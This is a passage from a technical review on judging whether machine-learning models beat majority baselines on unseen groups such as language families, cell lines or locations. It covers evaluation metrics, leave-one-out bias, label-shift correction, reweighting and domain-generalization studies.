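Zhang, Huang and colleagues also separated easy cases from hard ones in *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026), but their results were less encouraging. They paired each of three pretrained models, called encoders, with the same decoder, a network that turns an encoder's description of a cell into a predicted response. They tested each pair on about 1,000 held-out genes in each of four cell lines. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and observed changes. The right-hand column covers only genes whose observed response was unlike every response in that cell line's training data. The linear models received the same inputs as the decoder.

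| | All held-out genes | Genes with unfamiliar responses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean baseline | 0.257 | 0.073 |
| CPA | 0.384 | 0.117 |
| scGPT with decoder | 0.337 | 0.071 |
| scGPT with linear model | 0.367 | 0.140 |
| SE-600M with decoder | 0.374 | 0.093 |
| SE-600M with linear model | 0.377 | 0.148 |
| Tahoe-x1 with decoder | 0.438 | 0.140 |
| Tahoe-x1 with linear model | 0.398 | 0.159 |

Across all held-out genes, every model clearly beat the mean baseline. On the unfamiliar responses, scGPT with the decoder fell to the baseline's level, and the other two decoders were only slightly above it. The linear models did better there but still scored very low. The decoders had already trained on the effects of altering genes in the other three cell lines, so these genes weren't completely new to them. Part of the drop may come from measurement noise, which alone can make a weak response look unlike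 any other.

The two studies may not contradict each other, because a response can be far from the average and still resemble a few responses in the training data. For example, all the decoders did well on RPL6, a gene for part of the protein-making machinery, because the training data included similar genes. They did badly on SNAPC5, which had no close counterpart there. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* would count a gene as resistant if its response is far from the average, even if some training genes respond the same way.

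The training data contained more information than the decoders used. Zhang and colleagues averaged the five training responses most similar to each gene's true response, and this beat the decoders by 0.137 on average. The method can't be used in practice because it requires the true response, but a user can calculate the distance from the *predicted* response to the nearest training response. This distance ranked the predictions by accuracy almost as well as the distance from the true response did, and the 10% of predictions closest to the training data were about twice as accurate as average.

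In a stricter test, the researchers removed whole families of related genes from the training data of all four cell lines, much as SIGTYP removed whole language groups. The distance then became a less reliable way to tell which predictions to trust, and in RPE1 cells it no longer worked.

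## How can a test tell label frequency from learned structure?

Whether a model beats the majority baseline often depends on the score. Take the earlier model that, in unseen groups, finds 40% of the languages with a trait and wrongly predicts the trait for 4% of the others. If 50 languages out of 1,000 have the trait, the baseline wins on accuracy and loses on every other score in the table:

| | Majority baseline | Model |
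|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 93.2% |
| Macro F1 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.33 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 | 0.34 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.199 | 0.181 |

Accuracy counts every language equally, so the 950 languages without the trait dominate it. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that balanced accuracy equals the accuracy a model would have if all labels were equally common. Macro F1 also gives the labels equal weight, but it includes precision, so false alarms lower the score more as the trait gets rarer.

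Cohen's kappa asks how far a model gets beyond chance:

kappa = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

Here "chance" is the accuracy the model would expect if it gave the same number of "yes" answers to languages picked at random. This model says "yes" 58 times, which makes chance 89.8% and kappa 0.33. For the baseline, chance and accuracy are both 95%, so kappa is zero. The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between predictions and correct answers, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. (The baseline's answers never vary, so its correlation is strictly undefined, and zero is a convention.)

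Log loss is the average of −log(the probability given to the correct label), so it requires probabilities. The baseline's figure assumes a 5% chance that each language has the trait. The model's figure assumes a 61% chance when it answers "yes" and a 2.1% chance when it answers "no", which were accurate on known groups. If the model gave 95% and 1% instead, its answers would be the same, but its log loss would be 0.262, which is worse than the baseline's.

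Scores other than accuracy can also favour ignoring a rare label. Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, simulated two overlapping classes and looked for the cut-off that gave the highest Matthews correlation. With that cut-off, the classifier found 77% of the rarer class when it made up 30% of cases, 51% when it made up 5%, and 32% when it made up 1%. A cut-off can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier an input must be under the rare label than under the common one before the classifier predicts the rare label. When the rare label makes up 5% of cases, the best ratio is 19 for accuracy, about 7 for the Matthews correlation and 1 for balanced accuracy. When it makes up 1%, the ratios are 99, about 20 and 1. Balanced accuracy has the opposite weakness, because at a 1% share it can favour predicting the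 rare label even when that prediction is 99% likely to be wrong.

These differences can change who wins a competition. Opitz re-scored a 2017 contest in which 37 systems sorted tweets into positive, negative and neutral. Two systems tied for first on balanced accuracy. The fifth-place system had the highest accuracy, and its recall varied much less across the three labels (64% to 70%) than that of one of the winners (51% to 88%). Opitz also read 42 papers describing such contests and found a sensible argument for the choice of score in only about a tenth.

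### When plain accuracy is the right score

Accuracy is the right score when someone will act on every answer, both kinds of error do equal harm, and the labels will be about as common in use as in the test. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) state roughly these conditions in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* and think real decisions rarely meet them. Filling the gaps in a database might meet them if a wrong "yes" misleads its users as much as a wrong "no". In that case, the baseline is a better choice than the model in the table, however well the model does on the other scores.

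A linguist with time to read 50 grammars needs a good ranking instead. A doctor who knows how harmful a missed case is compared with a needless treatment can use net benefit. If the relative harm is unknown, Flores and colleagues recommend scores that average over many possible values. The Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, weights all ratios of harm equally, and log loss gives more weight to extreme ones. Researchers seldom follow this advice. In a review of 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, assisted by a language model, accuracy was the most common score at two of the conferences, and log loss appeared in fewer than 5% of the relevant papers.

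*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) gives stricter guidance for medicine. It checks whether each of 32 measures gives correct probabilities the best expected score, and whether it properly accounts for how harmful different errors are. F1 is the only measure that does neither. A win on macro F1 is therefore a poor reason to use a model, though it is a reason to examine the model more closely.

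### Scoring the items the baseline gets wrong

None of these scores shows whether a model's correct answers come from label frequency or learned structure. The simplest check is to separately score the items whose correct label isn't the most common one, because a model can get those right only by predicting a less common label.

Some of that success may be luck. A rule that predicts "yes" for a random tenth of the languages will find about a tenth of those with the trait. The model should therefore be compared with a random rule that departs from the most common label equally often. The model in the table departs 58 times and finds 20 of the 50 languages with the trait, while 58 random departures would find about three. The model has clearly learned something that distinguishes the languages, even though it is less accurate than always predicting the most common label.

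In their study of sentence pairs, Zhang and colleagues instead compared each language model's scores with and without the text, because a model that favours common values scores low on non-majority items whatever the text contains. This comparison cancels out a constant preference for common values, but not a change in how often the model predicts a less common one. Suppose "no" is the most common label, and a model predicts "yes" at random for 10% of languages without evidence and for 30% with useless evidence. Its score on non-majority items triples, although it has learned nothing. Its error rate on the other items also triples, so a researcher who reports both numbers, or the difference between them, will see that the evidence didn't help.

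Pooling many features can also inflate balanced accuracy. Always giving the same answer scores 50% on one yes-or-no feature. But the majority baseline scores 75.1% in *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models*, because the test mixes hundreds of features and the most common value is "yes" for some and "no" for others. If one feature were found in 90% of languages and another in 10%, the baseline would score 90% on the two combined without telling any two languages apart. Researchers should calculate balanced accuracy for each feature before averaging, or at least compare the model with the baseline's pooled score instead of with 50%.

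### Stronger baselines

A model can predict rare values by recognising a language's family or region. Yang and colleagues, who tested agents that read grammars, treat gains over the majority baseline as evidence that a model captures grammatical information. The gains don't support that conclusion unless the model also beats a rule based only on the language's family or region.

Suppose a trait is found in 30% of the world's languages but in 80% of one family. A model that answers "yes" for the whole family is right 80% of the time, while the majority baseline, which answers "no" because most languages lack the trait, is right only 20% of the time. The 60-point gain shows that the model estimates the family's rate well, but not that it can tell which members lack the trait. The right test compares the model with a baseline that predicts the most common value in the family, or in the region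 if the family has no known values.

In *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models*, whether one version of GPT-5.5 beats the baseline depends on which baseline is used. With correlated features but no related or nearby languages in the prompt, it scored 0.719, above the majority baseline's 0.653. Copying the answer from the three languages with the most similar known features scored 0.775. SoftImpute, an older method that fills in a table by assuming that a few shared patterns explain most of it, scored 0.821. Both methods used the rest of the database, which GPT-5.5 did not have. That is a reason to use them as baselines, because anyone filling gaps in a database can use the rest of it too.

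Cases where the vote of related languages and the vote of nearby languages disagree are especially useful. On a yes-or-no feature, exactly one of the two votes must be right, and a model that always followed the same one would do no better than that vote. Llama clearly beat both votes on these cases (the nearby languages' vote scored only 0.459), so it often chose correctly between them.

### Changing the input

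If a model uses its input, changing the input should change its answers. What to change depends on the suspected shortcut:

| Change to the test inputs | If accuracy stays the same |
|---|---|
| Swap inputs between languages of different families | The model is probably answering from label frequency alone |
| Swap inputs between languages of the same family | The model may be using only group cues |
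| Remove one kind of evidence, such as translations | The model doesn't need that evidence |

Blanking out the whole input is less informative, because a blank input is unfamiliar and networks can give close to the average answer on unfamiliar inputs even if they don't do so on normal ones.

A drop in accuracy can also mislead. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, removing or shuffling the translations in prompts with 256 to 1,024 sentence pairs seemed to lower Qwen's accuracy by up to 4.1 points. Most of this drop came from questions that Qwen never finished answering. It left 60 to 206 of the 4,084 questions unanswered per run when the translations were removed or shuffled, compared with 17 to 51 when they were intact. A test needs to count unanswered questions separately, or a failure to finish will look like the loss of useful evidence.

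A model's own account of its reasoning can't replace these tests. When the researchers shuffled 128 pairs of sentences and translations so that they no longer matched, a third of Qwen's outputs mentioned the mismatch, but Qwen was just as accurate as before.

A change in the answers also doesn't prove that a model has learned underlying structure. Once a cipher hid the language, translations did affect the answers, but mainly because the models copied the grammar of the language they knew. A further test is to change something that should make no difference and check whether the answers stay the same. The researchers did this by swapping the language of the translations.

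### Holding out groups and counting them

A model that passes these checks on familiar groups may still fail on new ones. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) advise researchers to decide first what will be new when the model is in use, such as a patient, a hospital or a device, and then hold out whole units of that kind. Repeating a random split many times makes the result more stable, but it still doesn't measure performance on new units. Researchers also have to tune the model without the held-out units, because units used to choose settings are no longer unseen.

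The uncertainty also depends on the number of groups. Baygin and colleagues count 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people as 30 units for any claim about new people. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) treats segments of drone radio signals the same way.

The model in the first table gets 18 fewer languages right than the baseline. If all 1,000 languages were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3 to 33 fewer, so the loss would look real. But suppose the languages come from 50 families of 20, all 20 correct departures are in one family, and the 38 wrong ones are split evenly between two others. The interval over families then runs from about 84 fewer to 48 more. This interval is also rough, because only three families contribute to the difference. A common way to calculate an interval over families is to draw 50 families at random, allowing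 repeats, recalculate the difference between model and baseline, and repeat this thousands of times.

Researchers can hold out one group at a time or several together. Holding out one at a time leaves the most training data but requires a new model for every group. Researchers also have to choose between pooling all the cases, which favours large language families, and averaging over families, which gives a family of two languages as much weight as one of 200. Some look only at results for the worst group. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models for *Change is Hard* (2023) and found that better accuracy on the worst group tended to come with lower precision on the worst label. The methods they tested helped with misleading cues and rare labels, but not with groups missing from training.

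A low score in one family doesn't by itself show that the model failed there. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model will generally score differently across groups whose inputs or label proportions differ. The baseline's score on the same family gives some idea of how hard the family is, but recall and the false positive rate are more informative. If the model isn't told which group a case belongs to, pure label shift leaves both rates unchanged apart from chance, so a clear change in either means that something else about the group differs.

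### Is the baseline fair?

Some studies calculate the most common value from the test data instead of the training data, which gives the baseline information that the model may lack. With few test cases, chance alone inflates this baseline's score. If half of all languages have a trait and the test has ten independent languages, the most common value among those ten will be right for about 62% of them on average, although guessing from the trait's overall frequency has an expected accuracy of only 50%. The advantage can be much larger if the test family has an unusual mix of values. For example, if 60% of a family has a trait that is rare in training, guessing the most common training value scores 40%, while guessing the most common test value scores 60%.

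Zhang and colleagues took the most common values from all 2,467 languages in Grambank. The 24 unfamiliar test languages are about 1% of those, so including their values can hardly have affected the result. A stronger objection is that the models were not told which values are common worldwide. That may be acceptable if the question is whether a linguist should use the model or the frequency table. It is less fair if the question is whether the model can analyse a text, because a model could do that moderately well and still score below the frequency table because it didn't know the frequencies. Putting the worldwide frequencies in the prompt would easily rule out that explanation for a model that still scored lower.

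### The bias in leaving one out

Even a baseline from the training data can be misleading, because holding out a case changes what remains. When data are scarce, researchers often use leave-one-out testing: they train on all cases but one, test on that one, and repeat this for every case. Austin, Pe’er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, prove that this ties the training data to the answer. If K of N cases are "yes", the share of "yes" in training is

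(K − 1)/(N − 1) when the held-out case is "yes", and K/(N − 1) when it is "no".

A model that ignores its input and predicts the training share will therefore give every "yes" case a slightly lower probability than every "no" case. When the researcher pools the predictions, the ranking is exactly backwards, so the AUC is 0. A rule that predicts the *negative* of the training share also ignores its input, but gets an AUC of 1.

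The bias lowers a model's score more when its predictions depend more on the training average. On random data, where a fair test would give an AUC of 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23. Random forests and a nearest-neighbour method depend less on the average and scored 0.48. The bias is strongest for weak signals and for heavily regularised models, which a penalty keeps close to a simple answer. In four published medical analyses, correcting it raised the AUC by only 0.005 to 0.021.

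Austin and colleagues also held out up to 100 randomly drawn cases at a time, and found that the bias weakened as these sets grew. Holding out a whole group can instead strengthen the bias, because its members often share a label and removing them all shifts the label shares in the training data further. Suppose there are ten equally large groups, five all "yes" and five all "no". Holding out a "yes" group leaves four "yes" groups and five "no" groups, so the majority baseline predicts "no" and is wrong. The reverse happens with a "no" group, so the baseline scores 0%, while tossing a coin would score 50% on average. If six groups are "yes" and four are "no", the training majority is always "yes" and the baseline scores 60%.

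When a trait is rare, accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. If three families out of 50 have the trait, the most common label in training is "no" whichever family is held out, and the baseline scores 94%, as it should. But the share of "yes" labels in training is 4.1% when the held-out family has the trait and 6.1% when it doesn't. A model that predicts these shares ranks every family with the trait below every family without it, which gives an AUC of 0. An AUC below 0.5 in such a test therefore isn't evidence that the model learned a false rule.

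The bias also affects which model a researcher chooses. In data on complications of cancer immunotherapy, Austin and colleagues found that leave-one-out testing favoured weaker regularisation than a corrected test did. This could be a serious mistake for unseen groups, because weaker regularisation usually makes predictions noisier and leads the model to depart wrongly from the most common label more often.

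They correct this by also removing a random training case with the opposite label to the held-out one, so that the label proportions are the same every time. In the example with ten groups, this leaves four "yes" and four "no" groups, so the baseline has to guess at random. Holding out several groups at once also works if every held-out set has the same mix of labels, but Baygin and colleagues warn that an exact balance may be impossible when groups have to stay whole. Austin and colleagues advise against adjusting the predictions afterwards for the training average, because it made some models look better than they were.

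If only three families have a trait, the correction means the model always learns from just two of them. Whenever the researcher tests a family without the trait, one of the three families with it has to be removed from the training data.

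## What lets a learned model overtake the baseline?

A researcher whose model loses to the majority baseline on new groups can add information, such as a few labels from the new group or training data from more groups. The researcher can also change how training uses the existing data, for instance by giving rare labels more weight. Adding information can improve both accuracy and detection of rare labels, while reweighting mostly improves detection of rare labels but lowers accuracy.

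### A few labels from the new group

Suppose 6% of languages have a trait, and a linguist has checked a few members of a new family and wants to guess whether the rest have it. The number of languages with the trait she must find before "yes" is the best guess depends on how alike the languages in a family are.

The beta-binomial model gives every family its own rate for the trait. These rates follow a beta distribution with two parameters, a and b, and their average is a / (a + b). If k of the n languages checked so far have the trait, the probability that another member of the family has it is

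(a + k) / (a + b + n).

The table compares two settings with the same 6% average:

| | Mixed families (a = 0.3, b = 4.7) | More uniform families (a = 0.06, b = 0.94) |
|---|---|---|
| Within-group correlation, 1 / (a + b + 1) | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| No language checked | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One checked, with the trait | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Four checked, all with the trait | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Five checked, all with the trait | 0.53 | 0.84 |

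The best guess changes to "yes" only when the checked languages with the trait outnumber those without it by more than b − a. In mixed families, b − a is 4.4, so it takes five languages with the trait to change the guess if none without it have been checked. In more uniform families, b − a is 0.88, so one is enough.

Checking one language in each of the more uniform families would raise recall on the remaining languages from zero to 53%. Accuracy would rise only from 94% to 94.4%, because 47% of the "yes" predictions would be wrong. Only about one mixed family in 1,200 would have the trait in all of the first five languages the linguist checked, so five labels per family would almost never change a prediction.

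Learned models can also benefit from evidence other than labels for the trait itself. The best SIGTYP systems gained from the test language's other features, and language models gained from the feature values of neighbouring languages.

These calculations also assume that the linguist knows a and b. In practice, the linguist has to estimate them from the training families, and a handful of families is too few to show how uniform families usually are.

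### More groups or more cases per group

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, proved a limit on how much worse a trained model can do on new groups than the best possible model of the same type. With n training groups of m cases each, the limit shrinks roughly in proportion to

1/√(mn) + 1/√n.

Adding cases from new or existing groups reduces 1/√(mn), but only adding groups reduces 1/√n. For 50 families of 20 languages, the sum of the two terms is 0.173. Doubling the number of languages in each family lowers it to 0.164, while doubling the number of families lowers it to 0.122, although both give 2,000 languages. The calculation ignores constants, and real errors can be far below the limit, so the comparison is more informative than the numbers. The proof also assumes that training and test groups are random draws from the same pool, which is doubtful for languages if linguists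 have documented some kinds of family much better than others.

The same theory suggests that a model needs stronger regularisation for new groups than for familiar ones. Li and his co-authors recommend choosing the strength of regularisation by holding out whole groups. When a label is rare, stronger regularisation should also make the model predict it by mistake less often.

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, asked how many groups a model must be trained on to do well on new ones. They assumed that some classifier of the chosen type does reasonably well on every group, for example with an error of at most 30%. Other classifiers may do well on the training groups but badly elsewhere. To measure this, they defined a set of groups as "shattered" if, for every way of dividing it in two, some classifier has a low error on one part and a high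 error on the other. The size of the largest shattered set is called the domain shattering dimension. They proved that the number of groups needed grows roughly in proportion to this dimension, which is 1 if all groups are similar.

This guarantee is weak for rare traits. If fewer than 30% of the languages in every family have a trait, always answering "no" already meets the 30% target. Beating the majority baseline requires a much stricter target, and there may be no classifier that meets it in every family.

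Experiments with robots support collecting data from more groups rather than more data from each group. Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*, trained models to steer small sidewalk robots from camera images and tested them in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana. They removed training data from within 95 kilometres of the test sites. Each doubling of the number of training locations cut navigation failures by about 15%, while more driving in the same locations soon stopped helping. At that rate, halving the failures takes about 19 times as many locations.

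Data from the test sites themselves also worked better as an addition to varied data than as a replacement for it. A model trained on 153 other locations needed 0.86 human interventions per 100 metres, and adding 25 hours of driving from each test site lowered this to 0.67. Models trained only on the 25 local hours needed 1.86, although one of the four always drove straight ahead for unknown reasons, which probably exaggerates the difference.

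*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports a similar pattern for robots that handle objects, where adding new places and objects helped more than adding demonstrations with the old ones. The kind of variety also matters. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), training on more scenes with a single object raised performance in unseen scenes by 31 or 36.5 percentage points, depending on the training method. On unseen objects, both methods at first did worse than the starting model, and only one recovered as scenes were added. By the same logic, someone who wants predictions for new language families should add families rather than more branches of the families already in the data.

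### Adjusting to new label proportions

Even without labels, the cases in a new group can reveal that its label proportions differ from those in training. Under pure label shift, where inputs given a label stay the same, a researcher can correct a model's probabilities without retraining it:

new P(y | x) ∝ old P(y | x) × new share of y / old share of y.

In the earlier example, a feverish patient had about a 30% chance of infection at a hospital where 5% of patients were infected. At a hospital where 30% are infected, the correction multiplies the probability of "yes" by 6 and the probability of "no" by 0.74. Rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives a 77% chance of infection.

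The inputs alone are enough to calculate the new share. In that example, 80% of infected patients and 10% of uninfected patients have a fever. If 31% of patients at the new hospital have a fever, then 30% must be infected, because 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.31.

*Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) used expectation-maximisation for complicated inputs such as images. The method estimates the share of each combination of the label and a second attribute, such as a patient's demographic group, in the new data. It starts with a guess at these shares, uses it to correct every case's probabilities, averages them to get a better guess, and repeats. It can therefore adjust when the label and the attribute go together more or less often than before, but the training data must include the attribute. When these shares changed, the method beat both ordinary training and methods designed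 to ignore the attribute, on image, text and chest X-ray data.

The correction fails if the inputs that go with each label also change, as they do when hospitals stain tissue differently. Sun and colleagues note that no single adaptation method works for every kind of shift. The correction also can't introduce a label that never occurs in training, because that label's old share is zero.

Expectation-maximisation also needs accurate probabilities, which a network may not give on unfamiliar inputs. If the network gives the training proportions for every case, any new label proportions fit its outputs equally well, so the method returns the proportions it started with.

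A model with this correction might beat the majority baseline only because the correction detects that a different label is most common in the new group. A fair comparison would therefore let the baseline use the estimated label shares too.

### Giving rare labels more weight

When there is no information about the new group, researchers can still change how the model learns from the old ones. Undersampling discards cases with the common label until all labels are equally frequent. Logit adjustment keeps every case but subtracts the logarithm of each label's training share from its score:

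adjusted score of y = log P(y | x) − log P(y).

The classifier then picks the label with the highest adjusted score. If 5% of the training languages have a trait, the adjustment raises the log-odds of "yes" by 2.94, which multiplies the odds by 19. Alavi (2026) shows in *Peel, Don't Whack* that, for a simplified linear model, ordinary training gives the common label exactly this advantage.

Both methods make a classifier ask which label would make the input more likely, instead of which label is more likely given the input. Suppose the inputs sort 1,000 languages into three types:

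| Evidence for the trait | Languages with it | Languages without it | True probability | Probability after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 15 | 5 | 75% | 98% |
| Weak | 25 | 155 | 14% | 75% |
| None | 10 | 790 | 1% | 19% |

An ordinary classifier predicts the trait only where the evidence for it is strong. It finds 15 of the 50 languages with the trait and is 96% accurate, one point above the majority baseline. A balanced classifier also predicts the trait where the evidence is weak. It finds 40 of the 50 but is only 83% accurate, 12 points below the baseline. Both classifiers have learned the same relation between the evidence and the trait. Balancing changed only the cut-off, so adding log P(y) back to the scores would restore the original predictions.

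Balancing during training can do more than this, because it can change what a flexible model learns. Suomela and colleagues found that robots using models trained with the ordinary squared error drove straight ahead unless they were about to hit something, since most of the training data showed robots driving straight. When examples of turning counted up to ten times as much in training, the robots followed their goals better.

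Discarding data can also work well. In *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023) compared published results for undersampling with those of the best method on each dataset. In CelebA, a dataset of portraits, the task is to say whether the person is blond, and fewer than 1% of the training pictures show blond men. Undersampling to equal numbers of blond and non-blond men and women discards 97% of the data, but accuracy on the group where the classifier did worst was still 85.6%, compared with 86.9% for the best method. Undersampling did less well on MultiNLI, where the task is to say whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. It scored 68.9%, compared with 78.0% for the best method.

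Chatterji and colleagues also proved that rare cases limit what any such method can achieve. For two labels that are equally common in the test, they showed that the worst-case gap to the best possible classifier is at least

1 / (600 × n^(1/3)),

where n is the number of training cases with the rare label. The number of common cases doesn't appear in the formula, so even an unlimited supply of them can't close the gap. Halving this limit takes eight times as many rare cases. A method can do better only if it uses some additional knowledge about the problem.

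They tested the prediction by training networks to tell cats from dogs, starting with 2,500 pictures of cats and 500 of dogs. Adding only dog pictures raised accuracy by about six percentage points. Adding only cat pictures raised accuracy little or not at all, and sometimes lowered it. Both results held for networks that gave rare cases more weight and for networks trained with the VS loss, which includes a form of logit adjustment.

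Balancing the labels doesn't reliably help on new groups, even when measured by scores that favour rare labels. In the wildlife-camera study, for example, giving every species equal weight lowered macro F1 on new cameras.

### Retraining the last layer and training for the worst group

Sometimes a network has learned useful features but gives a misleading feature too much weight in its last layer. Deep feature reweighting retrains only that layer, using held-out data with equal numbers of examples from each group, and keeps the rest of the network fixed. A "group" is a combination of a label and a misleading cue, such as blond men, and every group appears in the training data.

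Another method, Group DRO, trains the whole network to minimise the highest average loss of any group instead of the average loss over all cases. The group on which the network is currently doing worst therefore gets the most weight.

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, compared these methods on two image datasets and two text datasets. The table gives accuracy on the worst group:

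| | Birds on land or water | Blond hair | Toxic comments | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with balanced labels | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |
| Trained for the worst group | 90.7% | 90.6% | 80.4% | 73.5% |

On three of the datasets, both methods greatly improved on ordinary training with balanced labels. The figures for worst-group training come from earlier papers, so small differences between the last two rows mean little. LaBonte and colleagues also found that retraining the last layer with only the labels balanced gave, on average, 94% of the worst-group accuracy that balancing the groups gave. This is useful when nobody has recorded which cases contain the misleading cue.

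The gains don't automatically carry over to a group with no members in training. Yang and colleagues tested both methods in *Change is Hard* and found almost no benefit for missing groups. Worst-group training has some theoretical support when there are many training groups, since the learning procedure that Dwork and colleagues analysed also minimises the highest error across groups.

Reweighting can't supply a relation that the data don't contain. Suppose that in every training family, the languages with some trait are exactly those with postpositions, and also exactly those with case endings. In a new family, some languages have postpositions but no case endings. The training data can't show which property will predict the trait there, however much weight each language gets. A single training family in which some languages had one property without the other would help, as would a linguist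 who knows why the trait occurs. Alavi makes the more general point that two causal models can produce identical training data but differ in which input will remain reliable.

Ignoring an unreliable cue can also cost accuracy on familiar groups, where the cue may still add real information.

### Do special training methods beat ordinary training?

In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed, a collection of image datasets with a common procedure for testing methods on unseen groups. They found that no method designed for unseen groups reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training, which minimises the average loss on all the training groups together. Li, Gouk and Hospedales later suggested that these methods mostly differed in how strongly they limited the model's complexity, which would explain their erratic results.

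Some newer methods do better on these datasets. One dataset, PACS, contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, and researchers train on three styles and test on the fourth. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 83.8% for ordinary training, 81.1% to 83.5% for three older specialized methods, and up to 87.3% for newer ones. The best of the newer methods, GMoE, also changes the network's design, so its lead may not come from better training. On sketches, it scored 76.7%, slightly below the 77.1% for ordinary training.

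Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, ran a much broader comparison on data that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks with the same tuning procedure for every method. The table shows average accuracy on unseen groups for four of the tasks, next to a network trained on the new group itself:

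| | Ordinary training | Best special method | Trained on the new group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens (video and sound) | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures (video and sound) | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Faults in motors | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains from special methods marginal, but the gains for kitchens and motors were larger than that suggests. The best method varied from task to task, though. MBCD did best on the kitchen videos but came last on the motors, below ordinary training. Picking the best method after seeing the test scores, as in the table, also makes the special methods look better than they are. Training on data from the new group helped more than any of them. On motor faults, the best method closed only about a quarter of the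 gap to a network trained on the new group.

Pretraining on large image collections can matter more than the choice of method. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) kept a pretrained network fixed and compared methods for training a model on top of it. With ordinary training, accuracy on PACS was 93.2% for photographs and 37.6% for sketches. The paper's own method improved accuracy only slightly on photographs, which resemble the pretraining images, and more on the other styles.

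The training data of very large pretrained models may already include the supposedly unseen styles. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites 2025 work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which found that the apparent success of such models on unseen groups often comes from this overlap. A high score on sketches is then little evidence that a model can handle a style that really is new. The 2020 finding has weakened, since some methods now beat ordinary training on particular datasets, but nobody can yet count on one of them to do so on a new problem.

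### When holding out families did little harm

Holding out whole groups doesn't always lower a model's score. Harmsen, Garst and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies*, predicted how much training a language model on one language helps it with another. They had scores for 552 ordered pairs of 24 languages from an earlier project, ATLAS. Their random forest received 387 features of both languages from Grambank and WALS.

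Its predictions had a correlation of 0.705 with the scores when the researchers held out one language at a time, and 0.729 when they held out whole families. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first pools all pairs and the second is an average over nine families. Averaged the same way over the same pairs, the correlation for single languages is 0.671. Weighting families by their number of pairs gives 0.697 for single languages and 0.721 for families. Some families, such as Japanese and Korean, have only one language in the data, so holding out the language is the same test as holding out the family. For Indo-European, holding out the family instead of single languages lowered the correlation slightly, from 0.723 to 0.693.

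The test was also easier than it sounds. The researchers held out every pair with a language from the chosen family, but the other language in the pair could still have appeared in training. When both languages were new, the correlation fell to about 0.41 and R² fell from 0.49 to 0.14, still above the study's baseline of zero for always predicting the average score.

It is also unclear how much the model gained from grammar. When Harmsen and colleagues chose its settings without using the held-out language, the correlation for single languages dropped from 0.705 to 0.58. A similar model given only each language's script, family, genus, region and amount of Wikipedia text reached 0.57, so these group cues did about as well as hundreds of grammatical features.

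Adding features didn't always help. Grambank's features alone gave a correlation of 0.780, and adding those from WALS lowered it to 0.705. When the researchers gave each language another language's WALS entries, the correlation was 0.751, so the real entries lowered it more than the scrambled ones did. The forest had apparently learned patterns in WALS that held among the training languages but not in other languages.

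More languages helped, provided they were well documented. Adding Telugu and Thai raised the correlation for pairs of new languages from 0.41 to 0.51, although this also changed which languages were in the test. Adding Indonesian next left the correlation at 0.51, but then adding Central Kurdish, for which Grambank has only 8% of the features, lowered it to −0.01 and R² to −0.20.
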